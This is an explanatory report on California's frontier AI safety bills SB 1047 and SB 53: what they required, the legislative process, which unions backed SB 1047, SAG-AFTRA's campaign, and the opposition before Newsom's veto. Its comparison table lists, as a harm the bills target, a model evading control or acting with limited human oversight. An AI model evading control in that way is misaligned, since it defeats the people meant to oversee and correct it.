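# Union support for California's frontier AI safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

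## What were SB 1047 and SB 53, and what does a union's endorsement mean in Sacramento?

Senate Bill 1047 and Senate Bill 53 are California bills on the safety of frontier models, the largest and most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced both. SB 1047 would have required developers of these models to guard against catastrophic harm, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill mainly about public disclosure, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Both bills define a frontier model mainly by whether its training used more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

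Several labor unions supported each bill, although neither dealt with employment. Unions are a large constituency in California, representing 16.7% of the state's workforce in 2025 after adding more than 100,000 workers in a year, according to *State of the Unions 2025* (2026), a report from UCLA's labor research institute, IRLE. How much their support helped an AI bill depends on where a bill can fail in Sacramento and what a union does beyond adding its name to a list of supporters.

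### From author to governor

The legislator whose name is on a bill is called its sponsor in Congress but its author in California. A California bill's sponsor is the person or group that brought the idea or wording to the author, as the lobbyist Chris Micheli explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (2024). The sponsor normally campaigns for the bill until it passes or fails.

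Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). For SB 53, the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to the Senate floor analysis (California Legislature, *SB 53*). No union sponsored either bill.

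A bill starts in its author's own chamber, where the leaders assign it to one or more policy committees, which hold hearings and often amend it. It then goes to the appropriations committee, which estimates its cost. According to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*, a bill whose cost reaches a fairly low threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly) generally goes onto the "suspense file", and twice a year the committee announces in quick succession which of the hundreds of bills on the file will move on. The rest are dead for the year, and the chairs typically do not say why.

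Bills that survive go to a vote of the full chamber. Most need 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly and 21 in the 40-seat Senate. Because these are majorities of all seats, not voting has the same effect as voting no. The second chamber then repeats the process. If it amends the bill, the first chamber must vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence.

SB 1047 went through this process in under seven months, and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* shows opposition growing over that time. Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Two Senate policy committees approved it without a dissenting vote, it came off the suspense file in May, and the full Senate passed it 32–1. In the Assembly, the committee votes went from 8–0 in June to 9–1 in July and 11–3 in August. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate concurred 30–9 the next day. By then the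 bill had been amended ten times. SB 53 faced less opposition. PolicyRisk's *SB 53* lists votes of 37–0 in the Senate in May 2025, 59–7 in the Assembly in September, and 29–8 on concurrence.

The governor normally has 12 days to sign or veto a bill, or about 30 if it arrives at the end of a session. If the governor does neither, the bill becomes law, because California has no "pocket veto" (California Department of General Services, *BILLS (AB/SB)*). Most bills that reach the governor become law. Newsom vetoed 189 of 1,206 (15.7%) in 2024, according to CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit news outlet that covers the state government, and 123 of 917 (13.4%) in 2025, according to Micheli's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (2025).

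A veto is final in practice. The legislature has 60 days to override one, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*, and needs two-thirds of each chamber (54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate). It last overrode the veto of a bill in July 1979, on a measure restricting the sale of insurance by bank holding companies. *Data on California Veto Overrides* (Micheli, 2024) explains that some accounts give 1980 because legislators restored a single budget item that February.

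Legislators let vetoes stand even when they appear to have the votes to override them. CalMatters found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both chambers by more than two-thirds. Dan Schnur, a politics professor, told the outlet that legislators fear retaliation, because unhappy governors "tend to issue more vetoes", especially against members who voted to override. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested that legislators are also glad to let a governor kill a bill they would rather not vote against themselves. Wiener, whose drug-cost bill Newsom had just vetoed after it passed the Assembly 70–0, called the reluctance to override "a cultural dynamic in the Capitol".

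SB 1047 lacked the votes to override a veto in any case. Its 30 votes in the Senate were enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short. A union or anyone else backing a bill therefore has to persuade the governor separately from the legislature, and after a veto can only start again the next year.

### What the two bills contained

Descriptions of SB 1047 vary because the bill kept changing. A commonly used summary, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), dates from June and describes a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, that would have reviewed developers' safety certifications. Amendments in August removed that office and replaced a requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with "reasonable care", a softer and more familiar legal standard. The version that matters is the California Legislature's *Senate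 Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text that both chambers passed and sent to the governor.

Under that text, before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol with a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer had to carry out the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

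SB 53 contains no such ban. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state does not dictate the framework's conclusions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of the final version, calls this "a very light-touch approach".

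| | SB 1047, as enrolled (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who was covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million; also developers who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties fall only on "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million |
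| Harm in view | Mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with limited human oversight; comparable harms | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons assistance, autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model evading control |
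| Before training | Cybersecurity protections, full shutdown capability, written safety and security protocol, published with redactions | No duty tied to the start of training. Large developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework and review it yearly |
| Before release | Assess the model for critical harm, record the tests, put safeguards in place; no release if an unreasonable risk remains | Publish a transparency report. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments |
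| Audits | Yearly independent audit from January 1, 2026 | None. Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators |
| Incident reporting | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Liability and penalties | Up to 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety; also damages, punitive damages and injunctions | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
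| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; covered employees can bring their own retaliation suits |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, including contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Updating the definitions | A state agency, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models | The Department of Technology makes recommendations; the legislature decides |
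| CalCompute | A consortium to plan a public computing cluster, with a report due by January 1, 2026, if the budget funded it | The same plan, with the report due by January 1, 2027, on the same condition |

Fine-tuning, in the table's first row, means training an existing model further on additional data. CalCompute is the planned public cloud computing cluster for AI research. Wiener included it in both bills to widen access to computing power beyond the large companies.

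SB 1047's financial threshold was the cost of training a model, while SB 53's is the company's revenue. Under SB 1047, a startup that had raised enough capital to spend $100 million on one training run would have faced every duty in the bill, whatever its income. Under SB 53, the same startup, if its revenue were below the threshold, would have to produce a short transparency report and incident reports but would not be subject to the civil penalty.

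The two bills differ in the size of their fines and in what triggers them. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and these limits rose with the cost of the model. The fines applied only if people or property had been harmed or there was an imminent threat to public safety. A company that only neglected its paperwork risked a court order rather than a fine. SB 53 lets the Attorney General fine a large developer for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement or breaking its own framework, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

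SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to cut off their access. SB 53 has no requirements for cluster operators.

Both bills addressed mass deaths and damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Neither regulated jobs, wages or AI at work. They did not restrict layoffs, give workers a right to bargain over new technology, or set rules for automated decision systems, the software that employers use to make or assist decisions about hiring, discipline and dismissal. A studio that replaced an actor with a digital replica (a computer-generated copy of a real person's voice or likeness) would not have violated either bill. The parts closest to labor's usual concerns are small by comparison: the whistleblower protections, most of which SB 53 puts in the state's Labor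 Code, and seats for labor representatives on the body that plans CalCompute.

### The three main labor bodies

SEIU California is the state council of the Service Employees International Union and coordinates the political work of its local unions. As of August 2025, it had 17 locals with around 750,000 members, according to Ballotpedia's *SEIU California*. Its members include state and local government employees, hospital and nursing home workers, and faculty at California State University.

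The California Federation of Labor Unions, AFL-CIO, usually called the Labor Federation, is a statewide body of unions. According to its *About Us* page, it includes more than 1,300 unions with 2.3 million members, in industries including construction, health care and entertainment.

SAG-AFTRA is the national union of screen actors, broadcasters and other performers, with about 160,000 members. The Screen Actors Guild and the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists merged to form it in 2012.

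Adding these membership figures could count some members twice, because a local union can belong to both the Labor Federation and its own parent union. The figures also do not measure how many members knew or cared about an AI safety bill.

### What a union can do for a bill

Sponsorship is the largest commitment an organisation can make to a single bill. A sponsor helps write the text, works with the author's staff on amendments, recruits other supporters and has its lobbyists work on the bill for months. In the 2013–14 session, 67% of sponsored bills became law, compared with 43% of all bills, according to KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*. The figures are old, and they do not prove that sponsorship causes success, because experienced organisations tend to sponsor bills they expect to pass.

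Any support short of sponsorship is an endorsement, and the most common kind is a registered position. To register one, an organisation sends a letter through the legislature's online portal. Committee staff usually list the organisation as a supporter or opponent in the bill analysis that members read before they vote. An opponent can register as "oppose unless amended", meaning it will drop its opposition if the bill's author makes stated changes. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet held that position on SB 53 in September 2025.

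A letter takes little effort to write, and legislators consider more than 2,000 bills a year, so a union's name on a list of supporters may reflect anything from a priority campaign to a favour for an ally. The letters would help distinguish these cases, but the legislature does not post them. CalMatters (2026) reported that people must request these public records bill by bill from legislative staff, and that two bills introduced that February would put them online. Without the letters, outsiders depend on the analyses and recorded testimony. But Jerry Hill, a former Democratic senator, told CalMatters that some committee consultants slant the analyses. The committee's analysis of SB 53 also warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after late amendments.

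Testifying takes somewhat more effort. An officer or member has to spend a day representing the union's position in person, although most speakers get only a moment to state their view. The legislature records its hearings on video, so there is also a record of the testimony.

Once both chambers have passed a bill, lobbyists have only the governor and a few advisers left to persuade. A letter to the governor takes no more effort than a letter to a committee, but it arrives while the governor is still deciding and opponents are lobbying the same office. It may also use up some of the union's goodwill, since the union will have other bills on the governor's desk in the same weeks and may not want to press equally hard for all of them.

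Unions can mobilize large numbers of voters, which most advocacy groups and trade associations cannot do. The LA County Federation of Labor's *LA Labor Rolls Deep at 2026 CA Federation of Labor Unions* (2026) describes a March 2026 lobby day with legislators in Sacramento, attended by members of unions that included the United Auto Workers, the stage and film crews' union IATSE and the Communications Workers of America. Unions also use calls, petitions and rallies for this purpose. These efforts all take attention that members could give to their contracts and workplaces, so a union that turns its members out for a bill shows that the bill is a high priority.

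Money is the hardest kind of effort to connect with a particular bill. Unions employ lobbyists, contribute to campaigns and help elect the people who later vote on their proposals. In August 2026 the California Federation of Labor Unions announced endorsements in more than 150 state and federal races. A legislator who reads a letter from the Federation knows about those endorsements, even if the Federation has spent nothing on the bill in question. Heavy spending does not guarantee results, though. The League of California Cities was one of the state's top spenders on lobbying, but it came 71st in a CalMatters ranking, published by LAist, of how often organisations got their way on bills, with a success rate of 55%.

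## Which unions backed SB 1047, and what did SAG-AFTRA do for it?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, the bill's sponsors named five labor organisations among its supporters. Their press release, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the Iron Workers, the Labor Federation and the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), a union of grocery, retail and food-processing workers. It lists them together without dates, but they had done very different amounts for the bill. The Iron Workers and SEIU California took positions while legislators could still change it. SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom after the final vote, and its leaders and best-known members then campaigned more visibly than anyone else in the labor movement. The release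 is the earliest known evidence that UFCW and the Labor Federation supported the bill.

### Support while the bill was in the legislature

The first labor body on record supporting SB 1047 was a regional construction union, the District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity. It was the only union among the 41 supporters, including the bill's three sponsors, that the Senate Judiciary Committee listed in its spring 2024 analysis. Most of the others were AI safety groups, research organisations and startups. The council's reasons are unknown. It had no obvious stake in how companies test frontier models, and no letter or statement from it about the bill appears to be public.

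No union spoke at the April 23 hearing in the Senate's other policy committee, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). Two of the sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, supplied the main witnesses. The three people who then spoke in support were a lobbyist for the third sponsor, the founder of an AI startup, and a representative of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology.

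SEIU California registered its support before June 18, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published its own list of supporters for the bill's first Assembly hearing. SEIU California was the only union among the 39 supporters listed. It was also one of the few that an Assembly member would have known from election campaigns rather than from AI research.

The Iron Workers were missing from the June list, but they probably still supported the bill. The Future of Life Institute was also missing, yet its representative, Landon Klein, spoke in support at the hearing that same day, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The startup Imbue had dropped off the list too, but the sponsors named both Imbue and the Iron Workers as supporters again in September. These organisations may not have sent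 a new letter when the bill moved from the Senate to the Assembly.

SEIU sent someone to both of the bill's Assembly policy hearings. On June 18 Kimberly Rosenberger spoke after the last opponent, giving her name and her union's support and explaining that she was "trying to be in two places at once". On July 2 Terry Brennand told the Assembly Judiciary Committee in one sentence that SEIU California supported the bill. No other union spoke for it that day, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Brennand was brief because the committee's rules allowed each side two main witnesses, with about two minutes each, and everyone else could state only a name, an organisation and a position. To make an argument, a union would have needed one of the main places, and the sponsors filled those at all three hearings.

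SEIU's support for SB 1047 came early enough for legislators to see it before every Assembly vote, but nothing on the record suggests that the bill was one of the union's priorities. Earlier in that morning's hearing, Brennand had thanked the committee for amending SB 827, a bill to strengthen the inspector general of the Bay Area's BART rail system, and withdrawn SEIU's opposition to it. Under the amendments, the inspector general would have to tell employees before an interview that they could have a union representative present. Two other unions dropped their opposition at the same time. SEIU had opposed SB 827 until it obtained changes because its members' rights were at stake, whereas it had little to bargain over in SB 1047.

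### The supporters without a date

Neither UFCW nor the Labor Federation was on the Senate Judiciary Committee's list or the June list, and nobody spoke for either at the three hearings. They may have registered positions between June and the floor votes in late August, or written only to Newsom. No letter from either appears to be public. The sponsors did not say whether "UFCW" meant a local, a regional council or the international union.

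The Labor Federation's support was potentially the most valuable of the five, because the Federation is large and legislators seek its endorsement at elections, but it attracted little notice. The journalist Garrison Lovely covered the last weeks of the fight in two Verge articles, *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) and *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* (2024). Both named SEIU and SAG-AFTRA as supporters but left out the Federation and UFCW. Lovely also gave SEIU's membership as nearly two million, the figure for the national union, not for the much smaller state council that registered support.

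| Labor organisation | Earliest known date of support | What it did | Its own words on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers (California district council) | Spring 2024 | Registered support in the Senate | None known |
| SEIU California | By June 18, 2024 | Registered support in the Assembly; spoke on June 18 and July 2 | One-line statements at the hearings |
| SAG-AFTRA | September 9, 2024 | Wrote to Newsom; appealed to its members on X | Letter, quoted by The Verge |
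| UFCW | September 29, 2024 | Unknown | None known |
| The Labor Federation | September 29, 2024 | Unknown | None known |

The Writers Guild of America, which also struck in 2023 amid concerns about AI, is not among the unions that the sponsors named.

### The 2023 strike

SAG-AFTRA had more experience bargaining over AI than any other union on the list. Its members struck against the film and television studios for 118 days in 2023, and the studios' use of AI was perhaps the biggest obstacle to a settlement, according to The Verge. Actors feared that a studio could scan a performer once and then use the digital replica instead of paying the performer for more work. The agreement that ended the strike requires studios to get a performer's informed consent before creating a replica and to pay for its use.

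Jason George, a television actor who sat on the union's board and negotiating team, told Lovely that the 2023 strike had made members "very acutely aware" of how much AI would change. "We're the canaries in the coal mine," George said. This explains why performers were paying attention to AI legislation a year later, but the strike and SB 1047 dealt with different subjects. In the strike, performers were worried about losing work and control over their own image, and their opponents were employers who wanted to use AI tools, not the companies that build the largest models.

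SAG-AFTRA's public list of legislation for 2024 had 18 federal and state AI bills besides SB 1047, and most of them dealt with replicas, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of a person) and copyright. SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed that had no direct connection to its own industry.

### The union's letter

SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate while the bill was in the legislature. It wrote to Newsom on September 9, eleven days after the final vote, and at about the same time asked its members on X to support the bill. The Verge obtained the letter along with letters from the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women. The Verge's reporter, Lovely, received all three at once, which suggests that the bill's campaigners were presenting these endorsements to the press as a group, though Lovely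 did not name a source for the letters.

SAG-AFTRA wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", citing pornographic deepfakes made without the performer's consent and the theft of performers' likenesses. It said SB 1047 would make developers test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or the development of biological weapons. It argued that policymakers had a responsibility "to step in and protect our members and the public", and called the bill "a measured first step".

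The members' experience is weak evidence about catastrophic risk. A deepfake shows that an image or voice generator does what its makers designed it to do, but not that a larger model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Those tasks require different abilities, and making a pathogen also requires materials and laboratory skill. Nor would SB 1047 have prevented the harms that the union described, which were different in kind from the catastrophes that the bill addressed. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to come under the bill, so the models behind the deepfakes that had hurt SAG-AFTRA's members were almost certainly below the threshold.

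The experience better supports the argument that companies and lawmakers may not act early the next time. Performers won contract terms on replicas only after the technology had arrived and they had gone on strike over it, and in early September 2024 they were still waiting for the matching state laws. Acting that late would be far worse with a biological weapon than with a stolen likeness. Wiener had made a similar case in the hearings, using data privacy and social media as examples, and Fund Her's president, Valerie McGinty, compared AI to social media when speaking to Lovely.

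Even this argument has a gap. The performers' grievances were mostly against studios and the makers of deepfakes, while SB 1047 covered a handful of frontier developers, several of which had publicly promised to test their models. One well-known exception is OpenAI, which was accused in 2024 of copying the voice of Scarlett Johansson, a SAG-AFTRA member, for ChatGPT.

The phrase "first step" suggests a more strategic reason for the endorsement. A union that wants more AI laws benefits if the state establishes that it can regulate AI developers, whatever the first law covers. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, whose group had campaigned against deepfakes, told The Verge that SB 1047 was part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. On that view, the letter can cite both deepfakes and bioweapons because the same industry needs oversight, even if the union can't show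 that one danger predicts the other.

### AB 2602 and AB 1836

On September 17, eight days after SAG-AFTRA's letter, Newsom came to its Los Angeles headquarters to sign two bills on digital replicas that the union had worked for all year. According to Fortune (2024), AB 2602 requires a contract to specify how an employer may use an AI-generated replica of a performer's voice or likeness, and the performer must have professional representation in negotiating those terms. SAG-AFTRA says a lawyer or a labor union can provide that representation. AB 1836 prohibits commercial use of dead performers' digital replicas without the consent of their estates.

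The laws extended the gains of the strike beyond the union's own contracts. Fortune (2024) reported that SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, said state law now went further than the protections the union had "fought so hard for" in 2023. The laws also gave Newsom a public success with the union while SB 1047 was still undecided. That same week, he expressed doubts about SB 1047 in an onstage interview with Marc Benioff, the founder of the software company Salesforce.

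A person in touch with SB 1047's celebrity supporters, who asked for anonymity, told The Verge that some of them felt "Newsom has played them". They suspected that he had publicized his signing of the replica bills so heavily to give the impression that all the AI bills they cared about were now law, before vetoing what several of them called "the big one". Others still trusted him to sign it. This is one unnamed person's account of what other people believed, so it is poor evidence of Newsom's intentions. It does suggest that some performers saw SB 1047 as separate from the two bills that protected their own work, and more important.

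Other performers' groups also asked for the bill. The National Association of Voice Actors, which is not a union, posted a coalition letter dated September 19 that urged Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013 (NAVA, 2024). AB 2013 would require developers to publish documentation about the data they use to train AI systems. That bill was much closer to voice actors' livelihoods than SB 1047, because their recordings can serve as training data. SAG-AFTRA's leaders would soon argue for SB 1047 on its own.

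### The artists' letter

On September 24, more than 125 actors, directors, producers, musicians and other entertainment figures published an open letter asking Newsom to sign SB 1047. The signers included J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay, Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill and Pedro Pascal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom...* (2024). By the day of the veto, the sponsors counted more than 180 artists.

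The signers included Drescher, Joely Fisher (the union's secretary-treasurer), Duncan Crabtree-Ireland (its national executive director and chief negotiator) and 12 members of SAG-AFTRA's national board. Drescher, Fisher and Crabtree-Ireland had all posed with Newsom at the signing of the replica bills a week earlier. However, the letter was not a SAG-AFTRA document. Many of the signers were known mainly as directors, producers or songwriters, and the union had already sent Newsom its own letter.

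The artists argued differently from the union. They thanked Newsom for the replica bills and wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists" but "about protecting everyone". Threats from AI had once been science fiction, they wrote, but many leading engineers, academics and policymakers now took them seriously. They cited a letter from more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies, who believed that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In a passage that Deadline reproduced, the artists said SB 1047 would put in place the safeguards that these employees wanted.

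This argument is sounder than the one from deepfakes because it rests on witnesses with relevant knowledge. But it depends on those witnesses being right, and experts disagreed. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had told the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2 that it was too early to make safety tests compulsory. The artists did not claim any technical expertise and could not settle that dispute.

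They could add political weight with Newsom. "We voted for you," they reminded him, and they wanted to keep believing that he would stand up for everyone and "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". Several had also supported him in other ways. Abrams gave $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, and Hamill, Rhimes and Alyssa Milano were among his prominent supporters in the 2021 recall election. Fonda had campaigned with him against oil drilling.

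Sean Astin, an actor on the union's national board, signed the open letter and published his own letter to Newsom the same afternoon. Astin, who had recently completed a master's degree in public administration, argued that the state still needed SB 1047 because no other AI bill sought to regulate the largest language models and the computing clusters that giant technology companies use. The provisions on computing clusters had received little public attention, so Astin had evidently studied the bill itself rather than a summary of its aims.

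Before the open letter appeared, at least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had posted on social media in favor of the bill, among them Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Mark Ruffalo, Milano and Piper Perabo. Ruffalo warned on Instagram that AI could aid terrorist attacks, steal jobs and create deepfakes, according to the Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill*. Of these, the bill addressed only terrorist attacks. The comedian Adam Conover dismissed much of the talk about a "robot uprising" as marketing, but supported SB 1047 because he thought the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks and doing too little to prevent them. Performers who distrusted the companies could evidently support the bill without sharing its sponsors' view of the future.

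### Who organised the artists

The organiser of the open letter is not publicly known. Lovely's anonymous contact said one of the signers wrote it, and The Verge took this as a sign of genuine enthusiasm. The contact did not name the writer or say who collected the more than 125 signatures.

The bill's sponsors were recruiting well-known people that month. About two weeks before Newsom's September 30 deadline, their campaign site carried an appeal, *Help spread the word!*, asking creators and influencers to record a short video urging him to sign and to tell other influencers about the campaign. The sponsors offered talking points, a draft script and comments on the finished video. Some of the celebrity videos may therefore have begun with a request from the campaign rather than with the performers. The appeal does not mention an open letter, so it does not show that the sponsors organised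 one.

By the end of the month, the sponsors and the performers were openly working together. In the release on the veto, the sponsors invited journalists to contact the Center for AI Safety to interview five "SAG-AFTRA Leaders and Artists": Joely Fisher, Astin, George, Ruffalo and Frances Fisher, another member of the national board. They offered no interviews with anyone from SEIU, UFCW, the Iron Workers or the Labor Federation.

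Sponsors recruit allies for every contested bill, and a performer can read a campaign's script and still believe it. George and Joely Fisher also gave reasons relevant to the bill when they spoke to Lovely. George compared Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers, with the physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*. Fisher said that, beyond the protections Newsom had just signed, the entertainment community "also cares deeply about safe and responsible AI development".

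### How much did SAG-AFTRA commit?

SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047 on September 9, after legislators had finished amending it. The union therefore had no part in the choices that shaped the bill, including the August amendments that softened its legal standard, and it missed the chance to lobby the Assembly members who voted no or did not vote. The endorsement also took little effort. The union's known official acts were a letter and an appeal on social media. There is no sign that it bought advertising, held a rally or brought members to Sacramento for the bill, although it had the staff and public profile to do so. The bill's sponsors reported that more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September, but did not say how many were performers.

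A more charitable explanation for the timing is that SAG-AFTRA may have waited until its influence would matter most. Its special advantage was that its leaders and members were famous and some of them knew Newsom. Those connections mattered little in a committee hearing, where its lobbyist would have had the same few seconds to speak as SEIU's. They mattered much more in September, when the decision belonged to Newsom, who had relied on Hollywood's support before and might want it again.

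SAG-AFTRA also took some risk by writing to Newsom on September 9, before he had signed its own replica bills, AB 2602 and AB 1836. A union interested only in those bills would have had good reason not to press him on a third that the technology industry was fighting hard. The risk was probably small, since the replica bills were popular enough for Newsom to sign them at the union's headquarters.

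The strongest evidence of SAG-AFTRA's commitment to SB 1047 comes from the week after Newsom signed what the union had wanted from the session. Its president, secretary-treasurer, chief negotiator and a dozen board members put their names to a public letter asking him to sign SB 1047 as well. Newsom was friendly to the union but had openly doubted the bill, so the request used up goodwill, even though the bill offered performers nothing beyond what it offered the public.

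The officers signed the letter in their own names, however. A governor will take a letter signed jointly by a union's top officers as the leadership's view, but their signatures commit none of the union's money, staff or endorsements. SAG-AFTRA itself gave SB 1047 a modest endorsement, which was unusual mainly because the bill was outside its trade. Its officers and members did more as individuals. Newsom could turn them down without refusing the union anything it had gone on strike for.

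## Why did Newsom veto SB 1047 despite union support?

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out AI models by their size and cost instead of the danger they posed. Business groups had been making that argument to his office since May, and twelve days before the veto he said publicly that he feared the bill would hold back the industry. There is no public evidence that any one donor, company or politician determined his decision. But the bill's opponents had given him respectable reasons for a veto, and they included prominent Democrats who could share the blame for it. The unions had also given him little reason to fear the consequences of vetoing the bill.

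### Who opposed the bill

On May 8, 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce and nine other trade associations sent the Senate Appropriations Committee a letter opposing SB 1047, with a copy to the governor's legislative affairs office. Newsom's staff therefore had the business case against the bill in writing four months before SAG-AFTRA wrote in its favor. The signers included TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and the Software and Information Industry Association, which published the letter (SIIA, 2024). Some groups with a less obvious stake also signed, such as the California Land Title Association.

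More appeals followed in late August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto the bill on August 22 (*Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Eight organisations, including the Bay Area Council, NetChoice and TechFreedom, did the same on August 28 (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association wrote to him on August 30 (SIIA and CTA, 2024).

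On August 21, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing SB 1047 and copied Newsom. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavorable to AI development.

Two investment firms campaigned against the bill among startup founders and the public. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, launched a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Y Combinator, which funds and coaches new companies, wrote an open letter that more than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Both firms and OpenAI had registered lobbyists working on the bill by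 the time of the Assembly vote, according to *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024).

Democrats in Congress were the opponents a Democratic governor would have found hardest to dismiss. Representative Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 and said she rarely contacted the legislature about state bills (Lofgren, 2024). On August 15 she and seven other California Democrats, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, urged Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare move. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

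Business groups quickly used these statements. The U.S. Chamber cited Lofgren and Khanna in its letter to Newsom, OpenAI cited Lofgren and Pelosi, and the California Chamber of Commerce quoted Pelosi in *Vote “No” on SB 1047*, the notice it sent legislators before the floor vote.

### The arguments and the replies

Many opponents said that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models. OpenAI argued that risks such as biological weapons should be left to federal agencies with the expertise to manage them, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, that they had defended California's privacy laws against federal override but that the state should defer to the federal government on this subject. Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren on August 11 that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had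 passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, replied on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, that Congress could override California's law whenever it passed its own.

The supporters had the stronger argument. No congressional committee had approved anything of similar scope by the time of the veto, according to KQED's *California Blinks*, so without a state law there would, in practice, be no law.

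The dispute over open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify, was more evenly balanced. Lofgren warned that developers would stop publishing models if the law made them liable for how others used them. She also thought that a mandatory "kill switch" would deter entrepreneurs from building products on a model its maker could turn off. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations active in open-source AI, supported the goal of responsible development but also feared the bill would harm the open-source community. Wiener replied that the kill switch requirement covered only models still in the developer's possession. Gandhi pointed out that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would take over responsibility for its safety.

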